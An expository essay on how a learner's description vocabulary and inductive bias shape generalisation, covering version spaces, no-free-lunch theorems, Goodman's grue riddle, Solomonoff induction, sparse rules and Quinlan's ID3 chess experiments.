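# How a learner's description vocabulary limits what it can generalise correctly

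## What does it mean for a program to learn by generalising from examples?

In machine learning, a program learns from examples when it receives a number of cases, each with its right answer, and produces a rule for answering other cases. To train a spam filter, for example, people mark thousands of messages as spam or not spam, and the program derives a rule from them that it applies to unmarked messages. Generalisation is the step from the marked cases to the rule. Without it, a program has only the answers it was given. Minsky and Papert (1971) argue in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that a child who can recite a hundred sums such as 39 + 54 = 93 has not learned to add until he has a procedure that works on numbers he has never seen.

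A program works only with descriptions of cases, and somebody has to choose the terms used in them. These basic terms make up the description vocabulary, and each one is called a primitive. Primitives can be features, attributes, relations or, in a language model, fragments of words. A spam filter whose descriptions record only which words a message contains cannot learn a rule about the hour at which spam is sent, however many examples it gets.

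Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, gave the task of generalising from examples its standard form in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. The learner starts with a language for describing instances (single cases), a language for describing generalisations (rules that cover some instances and not others), and a matching test that determines whether a rule covers an instance. It also receives training examples, which are instances labelled positive if they belong to the target concept and negative if they do not. The learner must find a rule that covers every positive example and no negative one.

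The generalisation language is the set of all rules that can be built by combining primitives in the permitted ways. Different rules sometimes pick out the same cases, so the set of concepts (or functions) that the language can express has its own name, the hypothesis space. A rule is expressible if the language can state it exactly.

### Winston's arch program

Patrick Winston wrote one of the first programs of this kind for his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. The program learned about structures made of toy blocks. It turned each scene into a network of objects linked by relations that Winston had supplied in advance, such as contact, support and relative position.

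Minsky and Papert describe a lesson of four scenes. In the first, a brick lies across two upright bricks; the teacher calls it an arch, and the program stores the network describing it under that name. In the second, the uprights touch, and the teacher says this is not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds that they differ in the contact relation, and marks contact between the uprights as disqualifying. The third scene lacks the support relations, and the teacher says it is not an arch either, so the program marks support as required. In the fourth, a wedge replaces the top brick, and the teacher calls the structure an arch. The program now needs a term that covers both bricks and wedges, so it searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both and finds "prism". It then defines an arch as two upright blocks that do not touch and that support a prismatic body.

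Every term in that definition was in the program before the lesson began. The definition could use "prism" because Winston's stock of classes happened to include it. The only other class that contained both bricks and wedges was "object", the class of all bodies, so without "prism" the program would have learned from the same four scenes that any body may lie on top. The definition also doesn't explicitly mention a hole or passage, as Minsky and Papert concede, though an adult would probably think of that first.

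Once the program had learned "arch", it could use the concept to describe later scenes. For example, it could describe a jumble of nine blocks as a few arches in some arrangement. Adding primitives during learning in this way is vocabulary extension, also known as shift of bias, constructive induction or predicate invention.

Minsky and Papert also mention that what Winston's program learned depended on the order of the examples, and that a bad order could mislead it beyond repair. The program revised a single working definition, so an early mistake stayed in it. Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) proposed keeping the set of all rules that fit the examples so far, called the version space, and removing any that conflict with each new example. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

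### Four blocks and a shrinking version space

Suppose, for example, that the learner has to find out which blocks stay put when someone sets them on a table. This concept and the first two blocks in the table below come from Gordon and desJardins (1995), *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. A description gives a block's shape (cube or sphere), colour (red or blue) and size (small, medium or large), so there are twelve possible descriptions. A rule either fixes a feature or leaves it open. The rule "small cubes" fixes shape and size and leaves colour open. Counting "open" as a choice, there are three choices for shape, three for colour and four for size, which makes 36 rules.

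| Block shown | Result | Rules left in the version space |
|---|---|---|
| small blue cube | stays | 8: every rule that covers this block |
| small red sphere | rolls off | 6: "cubes", "blue blocks", "blue cubes", and the same three limited to small blocks |
| large blue cube | stays | 3: "cubes", "blue blocks", "blue cubes" |
| small blue sphere | rolls off | 2: "cubes", "blue cubes" |

The opening block leaves eight possible rules because a rule may either require or ignore each of the block's three features. The red sphere rules out "all blocks" and "small blocks". At this point, as Gordon and desJardins note, a learner that prefers colour and size might settle on "small blue blocks" and one that prefers shape on "cubes". Both rules fit the examples so far, but they classify a small blue sphere differently. The large blue cube then shows that the block does not have to be small, and the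 blue sphere shows that being blue is not enough.

The learner has not seen eight of the twelve possible blocks. Both surviving rules cover the medium blue cube, so the learner can predict that it will stay, even though it has never seen a medium block. Both rules exclude the four remaining spheres. They give different predictions for the three red cubes, and the examples are not enough to determine which is right. One labelled red cube of any size would leave a single rule.

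A program need not list the whole version space to do this. Mitchell shows in *Lecture slides for textbook Machine Learning* that every surviving rule lies between two boundaries, one holding the most specific surviving rules and the other the most general. A positive example can widen the specific boundary, and a negative example can narrow the general one. After the fourth block, the specific boundary is "blue cubes" and the general boundary is "cubes". A 1981 reconstruction of Winston's program at the University of Edinburgh also maintains an upper and a lower description of "arch", and it keeps prompting for examples until the two coincide.

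This certainty depends on the true rule being among the 36. Suppose the medium cubes came from a mould that rounds their undersides, so that they roll. The true rule would then be "small cubes or large cubes", which cannot be expressed in a language without "or". Both remaining rules would still wrongly cover the medium blue cube, and nothing in the version space would show the error. This condition, in which the true rule lies outside the hypothesis space, is called misspecification.

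In that case the vocabulary would still be adequate, since shape and size together separate the blocks that roll from those that stay. It would be inadequate if some small blue cubes had rounded undersides and others did not. Two blocks with the same description would then need different answers, and no rule over shape, colour and size could be right about both, whatever connectives the language allowed. An adequate vocabulary gives different descriptions to any two cases that need different answers.

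### Where the bias comes from

There are 4,096 ways to sort twelve blocks into those that stay and those that roll. The learner above considered only 36 of them, and that restriction let it predict whether the medium blue cube would roll. Mitchell defines inductive bias as anything, other than agreement with the examples, that makes a learner choose one generalisation over another. He proved that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalise.

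Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which comes from what the language can express, from procedural bias, which comes from how the program searches it. Representational bias covers the choice of primitives and of permitted combinations. Procedural bias covers the order in which the program considers candidate rules, such as a preference for simple ones, or a limit on how many it keeps at once. According to course notes from the University of Regina, Mitchell's procedure adds no bias through its search because it finds every rule that fits, so all the bias comes from what the language leaves out. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, chose this arrangement so that changing the bias would only require changing the language. They contrast it with the work of Ryszard Michalski, who kept the language fixed and had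 a user state rules for preferring one description to another.

Gordon and desJardins report that Paul Utgoff also supplied the usual terms for comparing representational biases. A strong bias has a small hypothesis space, and a weak bias has a large one. A bias is correct if its hypothesis space contains the target concept. Strength and correctness are independent. If cubes stay and spheres roll, the 36 rules form a strong and correct bias. Removing "shape" from the descriptions leaves 12 rules, which form an even stronger but incorrect bias.

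Strength matters because it governs how many examples a learner needs. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, use a standard result for a learner that picks any rule consistent with its examples out of *K* candidates, one of which is true. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending with a rule that errs on no more than a fraction ε of new cases, it is enough to see

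$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln K + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. Take cases with twenty yes-or-no features, and let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.05. If rules may only fix features or leave them open, *K* is 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, and 250 examples are enough. If every possible division of the cases counts as a candidate, the formula asks for more than seven million examples, when only about a million different cases exist. A strong bias is therefore a great saving, provided that it is correct.

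The same parts turn up in learners that look very different from Winston's. A decision tree is a series of questions about features, with an answer at the end of each branch. Different branches can lead to the same answer, so a tree can express any division of the twelve blocks. Its representational bias is therefore as weak as the vocabulary allows, and the choice among divisions depends on the search. ID3, a classic program for building decision trees, first tests whichever feature best separates the labels. On the four blocks above, that feature is shape. It separates them perfectly, so the program stops there, with a tree that classifies all cubes as stable, including the three red ones. That may well be right, but the tree does not record that "blue cubes" fitted the examples equally well.

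In a neural network, the description of a case is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and a generalisation is one setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The hypothesis space contains every function that some setting of the weights can compute. The search is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on the examples. In 1971 Minsky and Papert complained that perceptrons, the simple networks of the time, could learn squares or learn circles but probably not "circles or squares", and they suspected that no method of small successive adjustments could train deeper networks. Deeper networks now learn this way and can form their own intermediate features, though the designers still fix the input format. A language model is a network whose primitives are tokens, which are words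 and pieces of words from a fixed list. Its basic training examples are stretches of text, each labelled with the token that came next, and the rule it learns gives every token on the list a probability of coming next.

### New cases, and when to trust the answer

The formula above assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, with the same frequencies. Such cases are in-distribution. Out-of-distribution cases are unlike anything from that source, such as holiday photographs for a network trained on X-rays, or an email fraud invented after people marked the spam in the training examples. Extrapolation means applying a rule outside the range of values, sizes or lengths seen in training, as when a program trained on sums of up to five digits has to do a fifty-digit sum.

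Rivest and Sloan explain why the standard theory requires accuracy only on examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Nature may contain a few very bizarre and very rare cases, and it would be unreasonable to demand that the learner get them right. But Rivest and Sloan wanted the learner to answer "I don't know" in such cases rather than make a confident mistake. Their example is a learner applying the American tax code's definition of a dependent, which may not know whether a taxpayer's under-age great-great-great-granddaughter qualifies when all the generations in between are dead.

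They call a learner reliable if the program it produces answers "yes" only on positive instances, "no" only on negative ones, and "I don't know" otherwise. A program that always answers "I don't know" would pass, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with high probability its program gives that answer on only a small fraction of cases. As with the blocks, their method keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples and answers "yes" or "no" only where all of them agree. Usefulness is guaranteed only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples, but reliability holds for every case because the true rule is always among the candidates.

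People concerned with AI safety also want learners to be reliable in this sense, either answering correctly on unseen cases or giving a warning. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls for this in settings where new data may not resemble the training data and one mistaken prediction could be catastrophic. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) states explicitly that a reliable learner's guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and it names the assumption of realisability, which means that the true rule lies in the hypothesis space. If the true rule lies outside that space, all the candidates can agree on a wrong answer, as they did about the medium blue cube, and the learner gives no warning.

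## Why can the examples alone not settle what to say about new cases?

Each labelled example eliminates the rules inconsistent with it. But a learner without an inductive bias, which can state any rule in its language and relies only on the examples to eliminate the wrong ones, has no grounds for an answer about any case it has not yet seen, however many examples it receives. Mitchell's 1980 report contains a short proof of this.

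### A language that can express everything

Blocks that differ only in shape (cube or sphere) and colour (red or blue) come in four kinds. A concept is any subset of these four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 concepts. A learner whose description language can express all 16 sees that a red cube stays on the table and a blue sphere rolls off. Four concepts fit these two examples.

| Blocks that stay, according to the concept | Blue cube | Red sphere |
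|---|---|---|
| red cube | rolls | rolls |
| red cube, blue cube | stays | rolls |
| red cube, red sphere | rolls | stays |
| red cube, blue cube, red sphere | stays | stays |

The blue cube stays under two of the four concepts, and so does the red sphere. If the learner now sees that the blue cube stays, two concepts remain, and the red sphere stays under only one of them. The learner has then seen three of the four blocks and still can't tell from the examples whether the fourth stays.

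The same thing happens with any number of features. If a concept fits the examples, reversing its answer for one unseen case produces another concept that fits, because no example involved that case. The language can express this altered concept because it can express every concept. The concepts that fit therefore come in pairs that differ only on the unseen case, and exactly half of them cover it. Further examples reduce the number of pairs, but exactly half of the remaining concepts still cover any given unseen case. Mitchell concluded that such a learner does no better than a lookup table, which stores the examples and repeats their labels.

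A language whose rules can only fix a feature or leave it open has nine rules for the same four blocks. It cannot express "red or a cube", the concept in the last row of the table. After the three examples above, the only rule left is "cubes", so the learner predicts that the red sphere will roll. It makes this prediction only because its language excludes "red or a cube", which fits the three examples equally well.

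Mitchell's count shows how severe such a restriction is. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible instances and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, subsets of them. A rule can require a yes, require a no or leave the value open for each feature, which gives 3⁵ = 243 rules, so the language can express about one subset in 17.7 million. The restriction also lets the learner generalise from very few examples. Suppose the first two instances are both positive and differ in all five features. The only rule that covers both is the one that covers everything, so these two examples determine the answers for the other 30 instances. The unrestricted learner would still have 2³⁰, or more than a billion, concepts to choose from.

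Decision tree learners have an unrestricted language, and they can make predictions about new cases only because their search favours some trees over others. That preference is their bias. Mitchell's proof does not determine whether the bias should be in the language or in the search.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results, now known as no-free-lunch theorems, that seem to rule out a single learning bias that suits all problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each morning somebody predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A prediction method must give an answer for each of the seven records it might face (an empty one on the first morning, two on the second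 and four on the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. This is true whether the method predicts that yesterday's result will continue, predicts the opposite, or always predicts "tasty".

The version for classification is closer to the blocks. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of bowl. A learner that has tasted six of them faces four possible labellings of the last two, and whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one labelling, one right in two labellings and neither right in one. In general,

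$$\mathbb{E}_{f^*\sim\,\mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where *A* is any learning algorithm, *S* is the training sample, $L_{\bar S}$ is the error rate on cases outside the sample, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every possible true labelling *f*\* the same probability. The arithmetic is Mitchell's, with possible worlds in place of expressible concepts. But Mitchell's proof concerns a learner that has no bias, while this result covers all learners, whatever bias they have.

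On Wolpert's reading, "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Cross-validation, a common way of choosing between rules, tests each rule on examples held back from training and keeps the most accurate one. On his reading, this is no more justified than keeping the least accurate one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that reading because it relies on $\mathcal{U}$, which makes all labellings equally probable. Each case's label is then in effect a separate coin toss, so the sample carries no information about other cases. They argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that nobody has given a reason to assume it. They accept only the narrower conclusion that no method that uses data alone works in every situation. Many standard methods also use a hypothesis space, which the user chooses, and learning theory can show that such a method does well relative to that choice.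 *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no hypothesis space has a justification that holds in every situation. The theory can therefore justify a search procedure, but not the primitives it is given.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, go further and argue that the theorems should not influence how we build learners, because real data are very unlike coin tosses. They measure this difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short program: at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues showed that real labels often do have one, by using trained networks to compress the labels of several collections of tables and images. Even counting the bits needed to store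 the network, most of the compressed labels took up far less space than a plain list.

Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a matching preference for simplicity in the learners. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on the resulting pictures. The network predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Versions of GPT-2, an early language model, tended to produce repetitive sequences even before training, when their weights were random. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible hypothesis space with a mild preference for simplicity can work for very different subjects. The spread of one network design, the transformer, across text, images and tables supports this conclusion.

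This is a convincing reply to the claim that all learners are equally good. It helps less with cases unlike the training data, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate matter. It also needs a fixed language for measuring simplicity. To test GPT-3, they defined the complexity of a number sequence as the size of the smallest formula that generates it, using only addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position *i*. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 counts as simple because (2 + *i*) × *i* produces it. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed larger formulas. But with a different set of operations, other sequences would have had the small formulas.

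### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised this difficulty in 1946. David Hume had already argued that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. Goodman asked which regularities will continue, assuming that some do. Suppose a stone is "grue" if it is first examined before 1 January 2030 and is green, or is first examined later and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

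Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which terms one starts with. We need a date to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need one to define "green", since to them a green stone is one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen if examined later. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares them with programmers whose language has no multiplication but has a built-in function *F*(*x*, *y*) = 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*, which looks basic to them and contrived to everybody else.

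The difference is more than a matter of taste, as the example of a small learner shows. The learner has to tell emeralds from sapphires, and it describes each stone by two features, its colour and whether it was examined before or after the start of 2030. The table gives the four possible stones in two vocabularies.

| Stone | Described with green and blue | Described with grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
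| green, examined before 2030 | green, early | grue, early |
| blue, examined before 2030 | blue, early | bleen, early |
| green, examined after 2030 | green, late | bleen, late |
| blue, examined after 2030 | blue, late | grue, late |

The training examples are an early green stone labelled "emerald" and an early blue stone labelled "sapphire". The learner chooses the rule that mentions the fewest features. With the first vocabulary it learns that emeralds are green, and with the second that emeralds are grue. Shown a green stone in 2031, it calls the stone an emerald in the first case and a sapphire in the second, although the examples and the search procedure were the same. Both vocabularies are adequate, since each gives the four stones four different descriptions, and neither bias is stronger, since each vocabulary allows nine rules. If the language could express every subset of the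 stones, the two hypothesis spaces would be identical. The primitives matter because they determine which rules are short, or which can be expressed at all.

Goodman's answer was entrenchment. A predicate becomes entrenched when people have often used it successfully to generalise from known cases to new ones. "Green" has a long record of such use, which "grue" lacks. Stuart Russell's *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986) also describes how Goodman let rules support one another. For example, "all emeralds are green" gains support from the broader rule that every type of jewel is uniform in colour, which sapphires and rubies also support. Russell points out that Goodman described human practice without trying to justify it.

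W. V. Quine answered that good generalisations concern natural kinds. Green things form such a kind, unlike grue things. People have an inborn sense of similarity that roughly follows the kinds, because natural selection removed creatures that grouped things badly. This explains why nobody takes "grue" seriously, but natural selection worked on past environments, so this sense of similarity may not work in a new one.

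Neither answer transfers easily to a program, which has no ancestors and no record of successful predictions except what somebody gives it. Russell expected this to cause practical problems. Engineers can avoid absurd terms in the vocabulary they write, but an intelligent system also has to coin new terms, and without common sense it is quite likely to coin some as absurd as "grue". He also did not think that checking a term's form would catch them. For example, he imagined a weevil that lives only on treasury bonds that have not yet matured, for which a property that changes on a fixed date would be natural.

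Russell proposed judging a rule by wider regularities in the system's experience. A traveller who meets one Italian concludes that all Italians speak Italian, but not that they are all called Giuseppe, because people of one nationality usually share a language and seldom share a name. This standard counts against "grue", because similar terms have failed whenever their date has passed. For example, a term that switched from green to blue in 1900 fitted all the emeralds examined before that year, but not those examined afterwards. The argument is sensible, and it shows how a system could use far more of its data than the examples of a single concept. It would not answer Goodman's objection, though, because someone who starts from "grue" and "bleen" regards "green" as the term with the date in it. Russell accepts that the chain of wider regularities must eventually end in plain generalisation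 from instances.

Philosophers still propose solutions to Goodman's riddle. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, warns that ruling out "grue", which Goodman chose only as the smallest example of the problem, is not enough. A solution would require a general account of what separates the best current scientific models from their contrived rivals.

### Similarity has the same problem

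Some learners avoid explicit rules and give a new case the label of the most similar known case. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which shows that judging similarity also requires a bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe it as a precursor of the no-free-lunch theorems.

If every subset of two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, counts as a property, there are eight properties. The swans share two, {A, B} and {A, B, D}, and both lack two, the empty set and {D}, so they agree on four of the eight. Swan A and the duckling also agree on four, because they share {A, D} and {A, B, D} and both lack the empty set and {B}. The same is true of swan B and the duckling, so the duckling is exactly as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. With *n* objects, any two agree on exactly half of the 2ⁿ properties.

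People see the duckling as the odd one out because they count only some properties, such as size and plumage. The choice of properties can change which cases are most alike. Described by shape and colour, a red cube shares one feature with a red sphere and none with a blue sphere. If we replace colour with a primitive called "matched", which applies only to red cubes and blue spheres, we can still distinguish all four combinations of shape and colour, but the red cube now shares one feature with the blue sphere and none with the red one. A learner that copies the label of the most similar known case could therefore label the red cube differently under the two descriptions.

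### Can program length decide which rule is simpler?

Perhaps "green" and "grue" only look symmetrical because small vocabularies are arbitrary. A general-purpose programming language can express anything computable, so the length of the shortest program might measure simplicity independently of anyone's choice of primitives. Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea in 1964. His ideal predictor considers every program that reproduces the data so far and weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No real computer can do this in full, but the theory shows what a preference for short descriptions could achieve at best.

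The main argument in its favour is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages *U* and *V* (languages in which one can write any program), there is a constant $c_{U,V}$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c_{U,V}\quad\text{for every string } x,$$

where $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for *x* in *U*. The proof is simple. To run a *V* program in *U*, put an interpreter for *V* in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, whatever *x* may be. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example and dismisses the constant as irrelevant for strings that are long enough.

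The constant matters a lot for short strings. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that it can be arbitrarily large, and that the theorem doesn't show how quickly two measures come to agree as a string grows. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even so, a difference of 100 bits between two rules changes their relative weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

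How much this matters depends on what the measure is for. A plain list of labels for 50,000 pictures in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a few hundred bits more or less would not alter the finding of Goldblum and colleagues that such labels compress well. A much smaller change could reverse the choice between "green" and "grue", because the two rules may differ by only a few bits, and either one may be shorter. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the grue problem among the unsolved questions of Solomonoff's theory because adding the new predicates to the language makes the grue rule the simpler one.

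*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) formalises the point in a set of short theorems. For any finite body of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, one can construct a universal language that ranks those hypotheses in any chosen order, by assigning the shortest codes to the hypotheses that should come first. Choosing the simplest language doesn't solve the problem, because each language is the simplest by its own measure, and all the others need an interpreter. The theorems show that such perverse languages exist, but give no reason to think that anyone would write one by accident.

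Solomonoff's predictor can recover from a bad language, but only by making mistakes. Suppose the language makes the grue rule 100 bits shorter than the green one. Emeralds examined before 2030 don't change the odds between the two rules, because both predict that they will be green. The first green emerald of 2030 eliminates the grue rule. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite the general result that on any computable sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A change of language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes. They also note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the stretch one cares about, the bound does not rule out a mistake at every step.

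A system that acts may never recover from badly chosen initial weights. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses weights like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For an arbitrary computable policy, they built a set of weights that makes AIXI follow it. Most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so, so it never finds out whether departing would end its rewards. Its observations fit this environment and the harmless ones equally well, so the weight on this environment never falls. If the policy is to predict only every third digit correctly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, fewer than it would get by tossing a coin.

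The distorted language behind these weights can be very close to an ordinary one, at least in one direction. By Leike and Hutter's figures, an interpreter for the ordinary language written in the distorted one needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or ten bits when ε is one thousandth. The interpreter in the other direction is longer because it has to contain a description of the policy. One could therefore require short interpreters in both directions, but someone would have to choose the reference language used to judge what counts as short. An earlier attempt to find a natural language by averaging over the lengths of all such interpreters failed because the required average does not exist. Forced exploration would let an agent discover that the threat is empty, but the known method requires actions that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

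### Rules that use few features

Since every measure of simplicity depends on a vocabulary, one can instead take the vocabulary as given and ask what follows. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this for cases unlike the training examples. They start with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Nobody expects it to fail on a photograph with a yellow pixel in that corner. Yet the rules "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner" fit the training data equally well, where XOR means that exactly one of the two conditions holds. On photographs with a yellow corner, the second rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

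Their proposal is to prefer sparse rules, which depend on few features. Suppose that cases have *n* features, that the true rule *f* uses at most *k* of them, and that the learner considers only rules that use at most *k*. Write Feat(*h*) for the features on which a rule *h* depends. The number of examples required is

$$m\;\ge\; C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

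where *C* is a fixed constant and $\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the permitted rules on *k* features can label in every possible way. Given that many examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Every permitted rule *h* that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, even if the new cases come from another distribution, provided that the old and the new distribution agree on the features in Feat(*f*) and Feat(*h*) taken together. The other features may change in any way at all.

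The proof is short. Whether *f* and *h* disagree about a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features keep the same joint distribution, *f* and *h* disagree exactly as often as before, and standard theory already limits how often they disagree on cases like the training examples. The term *k* log *n* arises because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. It grows slowly, only doubling when the number of features rises from a thousand to a million.

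A learner can fail on new cases even if the features in the true rule have the same distribution as in training. Aaronson and colleagues take *x*₁ as the true rule and let *x*₂ be 0 in every training example. The rule *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ then fits the training data perfectly. If *x*₂ is 1 in every new case, this rule is wrong every time, even though the distribution of *x*₁ has not changed. A learner that preferred sparse rules would have chosen *x*₁ and been right. But it would also have chosen *x*₁ if the true rule had been *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and would then have been wrong in every new case.

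A user of the theorem can in principle find out which features a learned rule uses and check whether they still behave as they did in training, but cannot do the same for the true rule's features without already knowing the true rule. The theorem also requires that the true rule be among the permitted ones. A weaker version drops this requirement, but its error bound includes the best achievable error on the new distribution, which one cannot determine from the training data.

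Aaronson and colleagues found this pattern in American census data. They trained a rule on Californians to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. They had 711 columns of data and varied a penalty that controls how many the rule uses. With about 100 columns, accuracy was 87.5% on Californians held back from training and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it was 87.6% on the Californians and 77.3% on the Texans. The extra columns barely changed accuracy in California but lowered it by nine and a half points in Texas, and no test on Californian data would have revealed the drop. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared the two states one feature at a time, while the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and they do not know which features the true rule uses.

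The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues presupposes what they call distinguished features. In their version of the grue problem, a learner has to predict whether a stone is green from the date and from whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so sparsity favours green. But if a primitive that means "emerald" before 2030 and "sapphire" afterwards replaces the emerald feature, the grue rule needs one feature and the green rule needs two. The theorem remains true in the new vocabulary, but it no longer guarantees anything about the green rule, because that rule now depends on the date, which differs between training and use. Aaronson and colleagues openly assume that the world reaches a learner through particular channels, such as sight and hearing, and not as an undivided mass. For an artificial learner, the people who choose its inputs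 have to make that assumption true.

In a second, looser set of theorems, a rule may depend on any *k* weighted sums of the features, so it has the form *f*(*x*) = *g*(*Wx*), where *W* is a matrix of weights with *k* rows. The old and new distributions have to agree on the sums that the true and learned rules use, and on all combinations of those sums. Suppose that one engineer records the readings *a* and *b* of two thermometers, and another records *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The rule "*a* is above 20" uses one feature of the first record and two of the second, but it depends on a single weighted sum in both, so the choice between the records no longer matters.

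The loosening covers only changes of vocabulary that form weighted sums of features. The step from "green" to "grue" reverses a feature after a certain date, which no weighted sum can do. Counting weighted sums also weakens the preference that separated the two rules for cats and dogs. If both features are 0 or 1, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ holds exactly when *x*₁ + *x*₂ equals 1, so it needs one weighted sum, just as *x*₁ alone does.

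Aaronson and colleagues show that limiting the number of sums does not by itself limit what the rules can express. They take a single function *g* that alternates between 0 and 1 along a line, place points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis, and choose the direction of the weights so that the binary digits of its cosine encode any chosen labels. The learner can then label any number of points in every possible way, like Mitchell's unrestricted learner. Restricting *g* to combinations of a fixed number of polynomial conditions of limited degree prevents this. But the number of examples the theorem requires then grows in proportion to the number of features rather than its logarithm, and they show that the VC dimension has to grow that fast even for simple linear rules. A learner that relies less on the features it was given therefore needs many more examples to reach the same guarantee.

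## What happens when the right rule cannot be stated in the vocabulary?

The guarantees for sparse rules and for reliable learners assume that the hypothesis space contains the right rule. The rule can be missing for two reasons. The vocabulary may be inadequate, giving the same description to cases that need different answers. Or the rule may be inexpressible, as "small cubes or large cubes" was for a learner without "or".

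The two problems also need different repairs. When the vocabulary is inadequate, someone has to collect new information about the cases. When the rule is inexpressible, the descriptions already contain the necessary information, and the learner lacks only a term or a connective.

### Chess positions with the same description

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, applies this test of adequacy to the examples in a training set, whose features he calls "attributes". A decision tree can express any division of the cases that its attributes tell apart, so whether it can express the right rule depends only on which attributes the learner has.

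Quinlan wrote the tree-building program ID3 in response to a challenge from Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh. The task involved chess endgames with a king and rook against a king and knight. The program had to decide, from patterns on the board alone, whether the side with the knight was lost within a fixed number of ply (moves by one player). The endgame made a good test because a computer can work out the true answer for every position, so the labels are reliable.

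A list of the four pieces' squares would have been an adequate but nearly useless description, because a learner would have had to treat almost every position as a separate case. Quinlan needed attributes that gave thousands of positions the same description without ever grouping a lost position with one that was not lost.

One set of 25 attributes was almost sufficient, but it left eleven small groups in which positions that needed different answers had identical attribute values. A test on 1,000 random positions included none of these positions, so it did not reveal the fault. A random test is likely to miss them when the groups are small. If one position in 10,000 were affected, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all the affected positions about nine times in ten.

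A different set of 23 attributes was adequate for the two-ply problem. It reduced 1.8 million positions to 428 descriptions, and ID3 built an 83-node tree that classified them all correctly. The three-ply problem required 49 attributes. Finding them took about two man-months, while the learning run took 34 seconds.

Those two figures show that much of the knowledge came from the person who decided, before ID3 started, which facts about a position mattered. Quinlan reports that the 49 attributes each had two values, which allowed more than 500 trillion combinations, but 1.4 million positions produced only 715. ID3 only had to sort those 715 descriptions into two classes, because the attributes had already grouped together positions that could be treated as the same for this task, about two thousand per description on average.

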